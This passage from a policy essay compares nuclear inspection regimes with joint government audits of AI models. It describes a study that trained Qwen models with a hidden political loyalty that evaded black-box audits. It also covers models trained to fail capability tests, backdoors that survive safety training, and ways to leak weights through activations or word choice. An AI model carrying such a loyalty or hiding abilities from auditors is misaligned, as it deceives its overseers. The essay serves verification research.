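| Step | First time | Second time |
|---|---|---|
| Board finds non-compliance | September 2005 | June 2025 |
| Board reports Iran to the Security Council | February 2006 | September 2026 |
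| Council's response | Demand to stop enrichment in July 2006, sanctions in December | A meeting in late October 2026 |

The Board's second referral passed by 23 votes to three, with eight abstentions. Russia and China voted against it, and both can veto sanctions in the Security Council. They also voted against the agenda of the Council's October meeting, but the veto does not apply to procedural votes, and they lost by 11 votes to two. Grossi could therefore present his case, but the Council could do little about it. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a research organisation, called the referral "an exercise in futility" (Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026)).

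Even the first referral, which did lead to sanctions, initially reduced access. Iran responded by ceasing to apply the Additional Protocol, which it had been observing voluntarily. The sanctions later helped persuade Iran to sign the 2015 deal, which gave inspectors more access than they had ever had there, but that took nine years, during which Iran built thousands of centrifuges. If the great powers agree, referral can lead to penalties for a host that refuses inspections, but it cannot force the host to let inspectors in.

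### Do only friendly states accept inspection?

Colin Gray, a strategist who wrote on arms control in the early 1990s, described a paradox in which states can reach a useful agreement only if they are friendly enough to do without one. If he was right, inspection also works only between states that hardly need it.

Much in the record supports him. Moscow refused inspectors for three decades and admitted them when Gorbachev wanted better relations. Argentina and Brazil began inspecting each other after their presidents had already toured each other's plants. New START's inspections did not survive the war in Ukraine. These cases also make inspection look better than it is, because in most of them the two governments had at least agreed to try it.

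But the paradox does not fit New START before 2020. The treaty allowed at most 36 inspections a year, and the two sides had carried out 252 by February 2018, exactly the maximum for seven years. The total had reached 328 when the pandemic began, enough for two more years at the maximum and four inspections in the last few weeks. The two sides therefore seem to have used their full quotas every year, including the years after Russia seized Crimea in 2014, the West imposed sanctions and Washington accused Moscow of breaking the INF Treaty. Russia also kept declaring its warheads for months after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022.

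The United States and Russia each had hundreds of missiles ready to fire at the other, and each learned things from inspections that satellites could not show. When the Biden administration extended New START in 2021, an official said the extension made "even more sense when the relationship with Russia is adversarial", according to the Congressional Research Service.

Iraq is a harder case for Gray's view, because few hosts have been more hostile to their inspectors. UNSCOM still supervised the destruction of more than 38,000 chemical munitions, and in 1995 it pressed Iraq into admitting a biological weapons programme. It could do this because Iraq faced sanctions and the threat of bombing, which nobody could use to put the same pressure on Russia or the United States.

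Hostility alone does not end inspections. They lasted while each government thought it gained more from inspecting the other than it lost by being inspected. They became fragile once one side was arming the other's enemy in a war, which is also when the information they provide would be most useful.

### What a refusal reveals

Other states learn something when a host refuses inspection. A state that is subject to inspection can cheat only by risking discovery or by stopping the inspectors, which everyone will notice. Without an inspection agreement, it could cheat without doing anything visible.

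When a host stops inspections, this is stronger evidence of cheating if honest hosts rarely do the same. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a host is cheating, and that a cheating host would stop inspections half the time. If an honest host would stop them 10% of the time, a stoppage raises the chance of cheating to 36% (0.05 out of 0.05 + 0.09). If an honest host would stop them 30% of the time, perhaps because of a war, the chance rises only to 16% (0.05 out of 0.05 + 0.27).

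American officials seem to have reasoned this way about Russia. They saw a political motive for its refusal to allow inspections and still judged large-scale cheating unlikely. Many governments treated Iraq's years of obstruction as near-proof of hidden weapons, and they were wrong. It is better to treat a refusal as a reason to investigate further by other means than as proof of cheating.

A warning also has to arrive early enough to act on. Mackenzie Knight-Boyle of the Federation of American Scientists says in NDTV's *US And Russia Enter Uncertain Era As Key Nuclear Pact Expires* that both the United States and Russia could quickly add hundreds of warheads to their missiles. That would be alarming, but each has submarines at sea that could still retaliate. Iran's neighbours would have much less protection if the missing uranium were used in a bomb.

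The wording of a treaty affects how clear a warning the other side gets when a host stops inspections. Because New START allowed temporary exemptions without spelling out their limits, Russia could claim in August 2022 that it had the right to refuse inspections, and Washington took almost six months to declare a violation. If the clause had required the host to name each site, give a reason and set an end date, Russia would have had to meet those conditions or openly break the treaty on the first day.

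## Auditing an AI model jointly: what must be shown, by whom and with what access

No treaty yet gives one government the right to inspect another's AI models. Rival governments could want that right because each may fear what the other's best model can do, or because both may need to rely on the same model, for instance to analyse monitoring data under a future agreement. In both cases, the host is the state whose developers trained the model. Auditors would mainly examine the model's *weights*, the numbers learned in training, and anyone who has the weights can copy the model.

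A joint audit might try to establish that the model the auditors are examining is the one in use, that it lacks certain dangerous abilities, and that it has no *hidden loyalty*, meaning that no one has trained it to serve a person or group its users don't know about.

### Identity and dangerous abilities

A host could show the auditors a harmless model and use a different one. Comparing cryptographic hashes of the two sets of weights would expose the swap, provided the auditors could trust the computer that calculated the hashes. But developers also give a model standing instructions before users interact with it, and an instruction to favour a particular minister would leave the hash of the weights unchanged. The audit's result also goes out of date as soon as the developer trains the model further. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that the Chemical Weapons Convention's 1997 procedures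 still largely work because the weapons have hardly changed, while AI abilities advance every six to 24 months.

Governments would have to agree on which abilities are dangerous. Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic, suggested a starting point to the UN Security Council in September 2026. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amodei wanted small agreements first, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then systems for governments to verify each other's commitments.

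A model that solves a hard problem in weapons biology has shown that it has that ability, but a model that fails may still have it. The auditors may have asked badly, or the developer may have trained the model to fail questions that look like a test. A finding that a model lacks an ability is therefore only as reliable as the auditors' efforts to elicit it.

The inspectors also have to keep their test questions from the host. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, gives two reasons: a developer that knows the questions can teach the model to pass the test, and a test of knowledge about biological weapons may itself contain such knowledge. This secrecy is awkward because New START gave the host 30 days to examine the inspectors' neutron detector, while here the host would have to accept a test whose questions it can't see.

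### Why a hidden loyalty is harder to find than a warhead

New START's inspectors could count cones because both governments had agreed that each one counted as a warhead. There is no agreed sign of a hidden loyalty in an AI model. A model's weights are a long list of numbers, and nobody can yet tell from them whether the model has such a loyalty. The loyalty appears in the model's behaviour, in circumstances chosen by the person who planted it.

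Suppose a planted loyalty appears in one conversation in a million. Auditors who hold 10,000 randomly chosen conversations with the model have about a 1% chance of seeing it, and even with a million conversations they have only a 63% chance. The real odds are worse, because anyone planting a loyalty would avoid triggers that auditors are likely to type.

A clean result may therefore be weak evidence that a model has no hidden loyalty. If the inspecting party initially puts the chance of a hidden loyalty at 10%, and its audit would catch one 20% of the time, a clean result lowers that chance only to about 8% (0.08 out of 0.98). An audit that would catch one 90% of the time lowers it to about 1%. So the auditors need to know their detection rate, which they can learn only by practising on models in which somebody has planted a loyalty.

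The two governments might also disagree about which biases count. A model trained mostly on one country's newspapers may flatter that country's leaders even if nobody intended it to. New START's rule that the host declares first could help. Before the audit, the host would list every way it had trained the model to favour or protect anyone. Auditors who found one missing from the list would have evidence of a false declaration, and wouldn't need to prove what it was for.

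### Searching for a planted loyalty

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on detection. Lamerton and Roger took three versions of Qwen-2.5, an openly available Chinese model, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights, and trained each to serve a particular politician. The model encouraged violence or sabotage if a user held extreme views and acting on them would help the politician. Otherwise it behaved as an ordinary assistant.

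The training set of 60,237 conversations included many near misses, in which the user's views would have helped a different politician or were not extreme, and the model refused. These made the loyalty selective. In new conversations, the model showed it in about 70% of the cases where it was meant to, and at most 1% of the time when the conversation was about somebody else. A version trained without the near misses backed the wrong politician in 19% of the conversations about somebody else.

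The auditors had *black-box* access, meaning they could put text into the model and read what came out. They tried five techniques, including asking the model directly, writing the start of its answer, and having it write both sides of a conversation. Each technique produced 30 answers per model at each level of prior knowledge.

| What the auditors knew | Best technique, models trained mainly on loyalty data | Best technique, models with the loyalty data diluted to 3–12.5% |
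|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% |
| When this loyalty appears | 0% | 0% |
| Whom it serves | 17% | 3% |

These percentages count individual answers rather than whole audits. The 17% was five answers out of 30, and the untrained models gave no such answers, so a real auditor with those five would have had something to pursue. But 17% was the best result among many combinations of model and technique. Lamerton and Roger also checked each suspicious answer against a description of the loyalty they had planted, and a real auditor wouldn't have that description. The diluted models, which are probably closer to what a careful attacker would build, revealed the loyalty in at most one answer out of 30.

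Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an automated auditor that holds whole conversations with a model. It couldn't reliably tell the loyal models from the untrained ones until it was told both whom the loyalty served and when it appeared. Even then, the smallest loyal model showed the behaviour in 40% of conversations, while its untrained counterpart gave answers that looked loyal in 70%. The untrained model would apparently encourage extremists of many kinds.

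An audit therefore needs comparisons. The 7-billion-weight model gave loyal answers 18% of the time when prompts named the right politician, and 4% to 8% of the time when the researchers substituted other politicians' names. Governments could run the same test with their own leaders' names.

Unlike most auditors, rival governments would have a short list of suspects. An American team examining a Chinese model would start with the Chinese leadership, the intelligence services and the developer, and a Chinese team examining an American model would start with their American counterparts. The last row of the table is therefore the closest to their position. They would still have to guess the circumstances. Covering 50 suspects and 1,000 possible circumstances, with 20 conversations for each pair, would take a million conversations, and the right circumstance might not be among the 1,000.

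Looking at the training data worked better. The researchers had another AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, read 100 randomly chosen training conversations and score each from one to five for how worrying it was. Where loyalty data made up 12.5% of the total, five of the seven conversations with the top score were planted. At 3.125%, one of three was. A sample of 100 would contain about three planted conversations at that level, so Haiku gave the top score to roughly one in three of them and raised two false alarms. Lamerton and Roger say one hit is enough to start an investigation, but at the same rate, a billion documents would produce about 20 million false alarms. They also warn that an attacker might write training data that looks innocent, and a host could withhold the incriminating files.

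All of this concerns small models and a crude loyalty. A model that encourages terrorism is easy to notice once it does so, but one that gives a foreign ministry slightly worse advice than it gives its own state's ministry might never produce an answer that looks wrong. A state planting such a loyalty would also have more money and better data than two researchers.

Deeper access looks more promising, though the evidence is indirect. Lamerton and Roger did not test it, but they cite an exercise by Marks and colleagues in which some teams trained hidden objectives into models and others looked for them without being told what they were. Methods that examine a model's internal workings could recover the objectives, while asking the model directly never succeeded under realistic conditions. They also cite work by MacDiarmid and colleagues, who detected planted behaviours with simple statistical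 tests on a model's internal numbers. It is not yet known whether such tests work on a model that someone has trained to defeat them, which is the question that matters to a government dealing with a rival.

### What each level of access reveals and exposes

The inspecting party will want more access than questions and answers. According to Harack, developers today generally give outside evaluators only that.

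| Access | What auditors can look for | What the host exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Questions only | Abilities and open misbehaviour | Answers that a rival could use to train an imitation, and ways of making the model fail |
| Internal activations | Patterns that appear when a text mentions a suspect | The model's structure and, with enough readings, its weights |
| Further training | Abilities that the developer taught the model to hide | What the model can do without its safeguards |
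| Full weights and training records | All of these, plus planted data | The model itself and the methods used to make it |

*Activations* are the numbers a model calculates as it processes a text. An auditor might compare the activations for two letters that differ only in a minister's name. Raw activations are no safer to share than weights, because they can be used to work out the weights. Much of a model consists of layers that multiply a list of numbers by a fixed table of weights. If the input and output lists each have 8,192 entries, the table has 8,192 × 8,192, or about 67 million. Each matching pair of input and output lists gives one equation for every row of the table, so about 8,192 independent pairs are enough to solve for the whole table, apart from rounding errors. A model produces a pair for roughly every word it processes, so its activations on a long magazine article could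 be enough to reveal a layer's weights.

An auditor could instead use activations on the host's premises, behind an information barrier like those designed for plutonium.

Further training is mostly useful for revealing abilities. If a few hundred examples turn a model that refused to discuss pathogens into an expert on them, the knowledge was already there. Further training is less reliable for removing hidden behaviour. Lamerton and Roger cite experiments by Hubinger and colleagues in which planted behaviours survived safety training, and training against them sometimes hid them instead of removing them. Auditing this way also creates a new and more dangerous model, which someone has to delete in front of both sides.

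Training records may be the most useful evidence and the hardest to obtain. They show how the developer made the model, and a good training method can matter to a competitor as much as the model itself. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) discusses monitoring the computers used for training, where the same buildings may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. An audited model's training records could also mix information about all three.

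Daley also describes how disputes over access can escalate. A host that fears spying restricts what it shares. The restriction leaves doubts, which opponents of the agreement in the other country use to demand more access, and this makes the host more afraid. Daley proposes measuring in advance what each monitoring method reveals beyond the agreed answer, and letting the host check what the inspectors collected and kept. He admits that nobody has shown this can work against a state.

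### Why a leaked model is worse than a glimpsed missile

An inspector who glimpses the inside of a missile learns something about its design, but her government still needs a factory, materials and years of testing to build one. Someone who copies an AI model's weights already has the model, and a trillion weights stored at one byte each take up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

A connection that carries a gigabyte a second would copy the whole terabyte in about 17 minutes, slightly longer than the time New START gave each inspector to view the covered warheads. The host can respond to other leaks by changing a password or moving a warhead, but it can't recall a stolen file, and the thief can keep copying it and train away the model's safeguards.

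The thief could also test the copy in private on millions of inputs, find those that make the model fail, and keep them for a crisis in which the host's army or power companies depend on the same model. Daley draws on work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare partly because the access that reassures a rival can also let it learn where to strike.

Strict limits on what leaves the room would greatly reduce the danger. A barrier that released 1,000 yes-or-no answers, at one bit each, couldn't give away weights that take up a terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. But it doesn't protect small secrets. A training method may take only a paragraph to describe, and an auditor who has read the description can remember it.

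### Refusing named auditors

A host will care a good deal about who the auditors are and will easily find out. START I's lists gave only names, which helped conceal missile specialists' expertise, but AI researchers publish under their own names. A host that found Lamerton or Roger on a list could learn from an online search that they had worked on detecting secret loyalties.

Suppose the inspecting party has 20 qualified people, of whom ten write tests, six examine training data and four can interpret activations. An audit needs a team of eight, including at least two activation specialists. The host refuses six of the 20. If it picked them at random, it would remove 1.2 activation specialists on average, and the chance of leaving fewer than two would be about 6%.

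But the host chooses deliberately whom to refuse. It names all four activation specialists and two test writers it suspects of working for an intelligence service, one of whom it expelled from an embassy years ago. The three refusal rules from the missile treaties and the IAEA lead to different results here.

| | Refusal for listed causes only | Refusal at will | Refusal at will, with review |
|---|---|---|---|
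| Refusals that take effect | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Auditors left | 19 | 14 | 14, unless the review restores some |
| Activation specialists left | 4 | 0 | 0, unless the review restores some |
| Suspected intelligence officers admitted | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the host can reject auditors only for listed causes, only the earlier expulsion counts. The team keeps its skilled members, but the host has to admit someone it believes is a spy. The host may tolerate that if auditors can only ask questions, but will find it hard to accept if they will work near the weights. The host might also create a cause by charging a researcher with stealing trade secrets.

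If the host can refuse inspectors at will, 14 people remain, enough for a team of eight, but none of them can do the part of the audit most likely to find a hidden loyalty. Fear of retaliation would restrain the host only if it also wanted to inspect the other state's models.

Review adds little if it is as slow as it was with Iran, because the host might replace the model before the review finishes.

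As with the IAEA, it would help to keep refused auditors in place until the host had accepted replacements with the same skill, except for two whom it could remove at once. The two suspected officers would then leave immediately, and the four specialists would stay until replaced. If the host immediately removed two specialists instead, the remaining two would be just enough, but the suspected officers would also stay.

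START I had separate rules for inspectors and monitors. The host of an AI audit might similarly agree to refuse auditors who only ask questions solely for causes listed in the agreement, but insist on the right to refuse at will anyone who handles activations or weights. This would address the host's fears, but the host would have the most freedom to reject the auditors who are hardest to replace. The arrangement would be easier to accept if the equipment prevented even a hostile auditor from copying anything, because the host would then have less reason to care who the auditor is.

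Each refusal matters more because there are so few people to choose from. Six names were 3% of an INF list of 200, but would be 30% of a list of 20. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that inspectors at the IAEA and the chemical weapons inspectorate earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer on advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Governments could afford the difference, since 20 people at $1 million each would cost $20 million a year. It would be harder to persuade engineers to spend some of their best years in a job from which a foreign government can remove them by letter.

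### Mixed teams, parallel teams or a neutral agency

Auditors from both countries could work as one team, see the same evidence and sign one report. Daley proposes something similar for monitoring AI training, in which a jointly governed technical secretariat would compare records and a jointly trusted panel would handle sensitive assessments. But the host country's members of a mixed team would learn how the audit works. They would see the test questions and could tell the developer which methods found nothing. A team with equal numbers from each side could also deadlock, as the missile treaties' commissions did.

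Separate teams can keep their methods secret, and a disagreement between them would show that something was wrong, as in the nuclear test trials of 1988. Parallel audits work less well if the host trained the model, because the host already knows whether it planted anything and a clean report from its own team gives the other side no assurance. They make more sense for a model from a third country, or one that the two governments built together.

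If two teams each had an independent 20% chance of finding a loyalty in the model, the chance that at least one would find it would be 36% (1 − 0.8^2). Teams that rely on the same published methods will tend to miss the same things, so their combined chance would be lower. A team that does find something must either reveal its method or ask others to trust its finding.

Daley suggests starting with parallel national or unofficial exercises that test what a verification system can detect, what it leaks and how fast it gives warning. For hidden loyalties, each side could plant some in an open model such as Qwen and let the other search for them. Both would learn their detection rates without risking a secret model. They would presumably keep their best planting methods to themselves, so the rates would overstate how well each side can detect the other's hidden loyalties. The group of scientists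 Daley cites as a precedent took two decades to develop methods for monitoring nuclear tests.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new international agency resembling the chemical weapons inspectorate. It would continuously monitor power grids, chip exports and cloud computing, and send inspectors when something looked odd. Unusual computing activity would automatically trigger a challenge inspection, so no state would have to accuse a powerful rival. This would help find an undeclared training run, but training a hidden loyalty into a model need not take an unusual amount of computing. For Lamerton and Roger's models, it took about 60,000 short conversations.

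A neutral agency would also have trouble finding and keeping staff. Most people who understand the largest models have probably worked for American or Chinese companies, so an AI agency would have fewer neutral substitutes than the IAEA. The chemical weapons inspectorate limits its staff to seven years, and according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues it already loses experience as a result. The same limit at an AI agency would leave people who had seen one company's methods looking for work at another.

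Neither the United States nor China seems eager for such a body. Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. China launched its own World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy, according to Roytburg.

### What governments have agreed so far

During Trump's visit to China in May 2026, the American and Chinese leaders agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, lead the dialogue. They held the first session during trade talks in the United States between 20 and 23 September, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*.

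The two governments announced the arrangement at the end of Xi Jinping's state visit that week. They could not agree on a name, so it is the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" in the American text and the "AI Dialogue" in the Chinese one. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. Both provide for an exchange of views on risks and benefits, with another round due by November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

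On 10 November Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. Back in Washington, Trump said they had agreed to "some joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that neither their content nor a date for negotiating them has emerged. Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks included this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained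 how anyone would monitor compliance.

None of this gives either side a right to inspect anything. The incident channel resembles the notifications under New START, except that the announcement does not specify what a government must report. Exchanging best practices would let American and Chinese officials compare how they test their own models. This would be useful preparation for an audit, but it would not give either side access to the other's models.

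Voluntary evaluations go further in that outsiders examine a company's system. Harack describes a demonstration by Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute and the non-profit OpenMined, in which the participants inspected code together and then ran it on data that each kept private from the others. All three wanted the demonstration to succeed and any of them could have withdrawn, whereas an inspection right matters when the host would prefer to refuse.

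Trump told the Shenzhen summit that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Taken at face value, that rules out a neutral agency more clearly than it rules out inspection by a rival. Under the INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other without an international body.

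## Computers and test software that two rival governments could trust

Either government might have tampered with the computer that auditors use to run the model. New START's negotiators had the same problem with neutron detectors. A computer that can run a large AI model is much harder to examine than a neutron detector, and during the audit it holds everything the host wants to protect.

### One audit from start to finish

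The host would first hand over a cryptographic hash of the model's weights, before it knew anything about the tests. Otherwise it might train a special version to pass them. The hash should also cover the model's standing instructions, its settings and the program that runs it. The host can still cheat by committing to a model it does not really use. The inspecting party can steal almost nothing from a hash.

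The host then loads the model on a machine with no outside connections. The machine has to calculate the hash itself from the weights it is about to run, because the host won't let inspectors read the files. The host could rig the machine to display the expected hash while running a more benign model. The inspecting party could hide a chip in it that stores the weights or transmits them by radio.

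Both sides now supply tests. The host might include some to show, for instance, that a suspicious answer is common among models that nobody has tampered with. The inspecting party wants to keep its questions secret, but the host will refuse to run a program it has not read, because a program with access to the weights could copy them into the results. The two sides can address both concerns by separating the program from the questions. Both sides read and approve the program, which only asks the model questions and marks the answers, and the inspecting party supplies the questions in encrypted form. A host that had rigged the machine could still record the questions and train its next model to pass.

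Suppose the two sides have agreed to release a score out of 1,000 on each of 20 tests. Each score carries about ten bits of information, so about 200 bits leave the machine, far too few to reveal the weights. But if someone has rigged the machine to delay each score by one of 1,000 different intervals, the delays carry another 200 bits. The host could also change a score between the machine and the inspectors' screen.

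After the audit, the host will want to wipe or destroy the machine because its memory has held the weights, but the inspecting party will want to take it apart to look for tampering. The same conflict arises over a device used to measure a warhead, and the host will probably get its way here too. But the host can copy a model exactly, which it cannot do with a warhead. As long as it keeps the weights, the two sides can repeat the audit on another machine and use the hash to confirm that the model is the same. They could also keep the original machine switched off, under seals from both sides, until they settle any dispute.

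### Enclaves and their signing keys

Much recent work relies on *secure enclaves*, also known as trusted execution environments. An enclave is a closed-off part of a computer. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory, so that even the computer's owner should be unable to see or change what happens inside. The processor can also provide an *attestation*, a statement of which software the enclave has loaded, signed with a secret key that is supposed never to leave the chip.

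Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues built a small working version in *Attestable Audits* (2025). Their enclave starts from published software, creates a new encryption key and signs a statement covering both. The developer and the auditor check the signature, then encrypt the model and the tests so that only this enclave can open them. The enclave runs the tests and signs a second statement, which ties the score to the hashes of the model and the tests.

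The trial used Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, and 500 prompts from each of three standard benchmarks. The enclave ran on ordinary processors and produced 1.84 tokens (word fragments) a second, compared with 202 on a graphics chip without an enclave. At those speeds, a million conversations of 1,000 tokens each would take one enclave about 17 years and the graphics chip about eight weeks. The cost per 100,000 tokens was $5.80 in the enclave and 12 cents on the graphics chip.

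To fit the model into the enclave, Schnabl and colleagues compressed each weight to four bits. It then answered 51.4% of general-knowledge questions correctly, against 58.9% for the less compressed version on the graphics chip. A compressed model is in effect a different model, so a hidden loyalty might not appear equally in both. Graphics chips with built-in enclaves should avoid much of this problem, and the team expects they could reduce the overhead to about five times.

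Security is a bigger obstacle than speed. Harack thinks commercial enclaves are probably good enough for audits of commercial models, but notes that they were not designed to withstand attacks by great powers. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that the enclaves on Nvidia's AI chips do not protect against advanced physical attacks. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that an attacker can learn secrets from an enclave's power use and timing. These attacks matter because one side would probably control the building that houses the audit machine.

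Attestation also depends on who made the chip, because anyone who has a copy of its signing key can sign a false statement.

| | Host's country made the chips | Inspecting party's country made the chips |
|---|---|---|
| Forging a result | The host may be able to get the keys from the manufacturer | The host would have to extract a key from a chip |
| Stealing the weights | The inspecting party would have to break into the enclave | The manufacturer may have left a way in |

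If Chinese auditors examined an American model in an Nvidia enclave, they would have to trust that Nvidia had kept its keys from the American government. American auditors examining a Chinese model on the same chips would have less reason to doubt the score, but China would have to worry that its weights could be exposed. Either government could refuse the arrangement even if Nvidia had done nothing wrong.

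### Could the two sides examine the chips?

Examining specimen neutron counters made sense under New START because an examiner could work out what each part was for. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, has about 80 billion transistors. An examiner can see them only by destroying the chip, stripping away its layers one at a time and photographing each with an electron microscope.

The examiner also needs something to compare the photographs with. According to *COVERT* (2026), a paper on finding malicious circuits, existing methods need a clean reference design, access to the chip's design, or changes to the design that make checking easier. The manufacturer usually treats the design as a trade secret. Even with the design, an examiner could miss a change to the chemical treatment of a few transistors, because it alters how they work but not their shape. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*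 (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveys the available countermeasures and finds that no single technique gives enough protection. It proposes combining several, with neutral authorities doing the checking.

Testing the chip from outside doesn't help much either. Suppose a hidden circuit activates only when the chip receives one particular 64-bit number. A tester trying a billion numbers a second would need about 585 years to get through them all.

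Random selection for dissection also works less well. A terabyte of weights needs at least 13 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and one altered chip might be enough to leak secrets or change answers. Suppose a supplier delivers 100 chips, and the other side randomly draws 13 for the audit and another ten to dissect. The supplier does best by altering six, which gives it about a 32% chance that at least one altered chip goes into the machine and none is dissected. If the machine needed only one chip, the supplier's best chance would be about 4%. Both figures assume that the examiners recognise any altered chip they dissect.

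Dissection is even less useful for signing keys, because a correctly built chip looks the same whether or not the factory kept a copy of its key. *ZTEE2 Supply Chains*, a post on the research blog of the blockchain company Flashbots, questions whether inspection could ever show that a chip's embedded keys are trustworthy, but argues that a verifiable supply chain is within reach.

Joint seals carry over better to AI auditing. They can show that nobody has opened the machine since both sides approved it, but they can't show what the factory built into it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes adding a monitoring device to AI chips, inside an enclosure strong enough to resist a determined state. A sealed AI machine still needs electricity and cooling, and both can carry signals out.

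Kouzes and Fuller's advice to use an older, simpler processor can apply to the equipment around the main chips, but not to the main chips themselves, because a simple processor would take far too long to run a large model. A small chip from an old factory can calculate a hash or switch on a green light, and both sides could make their own.

The remaining remedy is for each side to supply a complete machine and run the same audit on both. The inspecting party could then trust the result from its own machine and treat any difference between the two results as a warning. Schnabl and colleagues suggest something similar with enclaves from several manufacturers, but caution that this weakens secrecy, because one broken enclave is enough to leak the model. The host would also have to load its weights into a computer built by its rival. It might accept that if the machine never left the host's building,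 could send out only 200 bits through a cable the host monitored, and was shredded afterwards.

Few states could supply such a machine. The Council for Science and Technology's *CST Advice on a Sovereign AI Chip Design Industry*, written for the British government, estimates that designing a leading chip costs $50–100 million and building a factory costs about $20 billion. The United States and China could afford both, but most of the countries that might want to join an audit could not.

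### Supervising a machine that neither side trusts

If examining the chips won't work, the two sides can check the data passing through the cables instead. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway for a whole data centre, meant to stop the host from smuggling out the results of undeclared work. Several of the gateway's parts would suit a single audit machine.

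The gateway calculates a hash of everything that enters or leaves and sends only the hashes to the inspecting party. A passive optical splitter on the fibre gives the host a copy of the signal, so the host can confirm that nothing else is being sent. The inspecting party can later demand the data behind any hash, which a secure facility checks without showing the data to the inspectors. If the host has misreported one record in 1,000, checking 3,200 records at random has a 96% chance of finding at least one false record.

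The gateway also has to remove messages hidden in the technical fields that accompany internet traffic. It overwrites some of these fields with random numbers. To prevent either side from choosing these numbers, each side's device commits to a number, both then reveal their numbers, and the gateway combines the two. The gateway releases data on a fixed schedule so that delays carry little information.

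The largest remaining leak is through the model's own answers, where a cheat can hide data by choosing between words that are almost equally likely. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this can leak about 0.1 bits per token even when someone checks the answers by repeating the computation. A data centre with 200,000 chips running at full speed could leak 40 million bits a second this way, or a terabyte in under three days. An audit of a million 1,000-token conversations could leak about 12.5 megabytes if the full answers left the building, and nothing by this route if only the scores did.

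Nobody has built the gateway. Cankaya and colleagues think a demonstration would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The design assumes that guards or sensors prevent any communication that bypasses the gateway, including by radio.

The secure facility hasn't been built either. Harack describes a neutral data centre that both governments oversee, where the host's earlier hashes would show whether it had brought the right data. If the centre were in the host's country, the host could lock the inspectors out, as Iran did, but if it were anywhere else, the weights would have to travel abroad. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Hardware AI Governance Lab* expects to publish its first hardware design profile in late 2026, and working prototypes would come later.

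### Repeating parts of the training

A trusted site could also repeat some of the model's training, which would help establish where the weights came from. During training, the developer saves a copy of the weights at intervals and gives the inspecting party a hash of each copy and of the data used in between. Later, the inspecting party picks some intervals at random. For each one, the site starts from the saved copy at the beginning of the interval, trains on the declared data and checks that the result matches the next saved copy.

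Suppose a training run has 1,000 intervals and the two sides repeat 20 of them, using 2% of the original compute. If the developer lied about 50 intervals, the two sides have about a 65% chance of repeating at least one of those. If it lied about only one, the chance is 2%. This is a serious weakness when the concern is a hidden loyalty, because the data used to train one could fit in a single interval. Lamerton and Roger's 60,000 training conversations would total 30 million tokens at 500 tokens each, while one interval of a ten-trillion-token run covers ten billion.

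If the last stage of training was short enough, the two sides could repeat it in full, which would expose any data secretly added at that stage. But even a perfect repetition shows only that the declared data produced the weights. Someone would still have to find any planted conversations in that data.

Exact repetition is also difficult. AI chips round numbers as they add them up, so the result can change with the type of chip or the number of requests it processes together. If the two sides tolerate small differences, a cheat could hide something within them. Cankaya and colleagues point out that engineers can now get identical results under fixed conditions, and that the Chinese company DeepSeek published software for this in 2026. Fixing the conditions may require the site to use the same chips as the developer, which again raises the question of who made them.

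Scher and Thiergart also suggest using repetition to check for secret training runs. A data centre could declare all the work its chips had done and let inspectors repeat a sample, to show that too little chip time was left for such a run. This requires trusted computers, which they call "a tall order", and they expect most of the methods they review to need years of research.

### Proving an answer without trusting the machine

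With a cryptographic proof, the inspecting party does not have to trust the host's machine. The host runs the model on its own computers and attaches a proof to each answer showing that the committed weights produced it. The inspecting party checks the proof on its own computer. It does not matter who made the host's chips, because a rigged chip could not produce a valid proof for an answer that did not come from those weights.

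Such proofs used to be very slow. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an older system, zkLLM, at 388 seconds for one run of a model with 7 billion weights. It also offers a much faster method, but each proof reveals some of the weights. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports faster proofs for larger models and describes FlashProve, a system from Anthropic. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) applies similar methods to training. These teams used different hardware and proved different things, so their times are only roughly comparable.

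| System | Largest model listed here | Time to prove | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 7 billion weights | 388 seconds for one run | Yes |
| Solberg's Sable | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |
| Anthropic's FlashProve | 401 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 | Yes |
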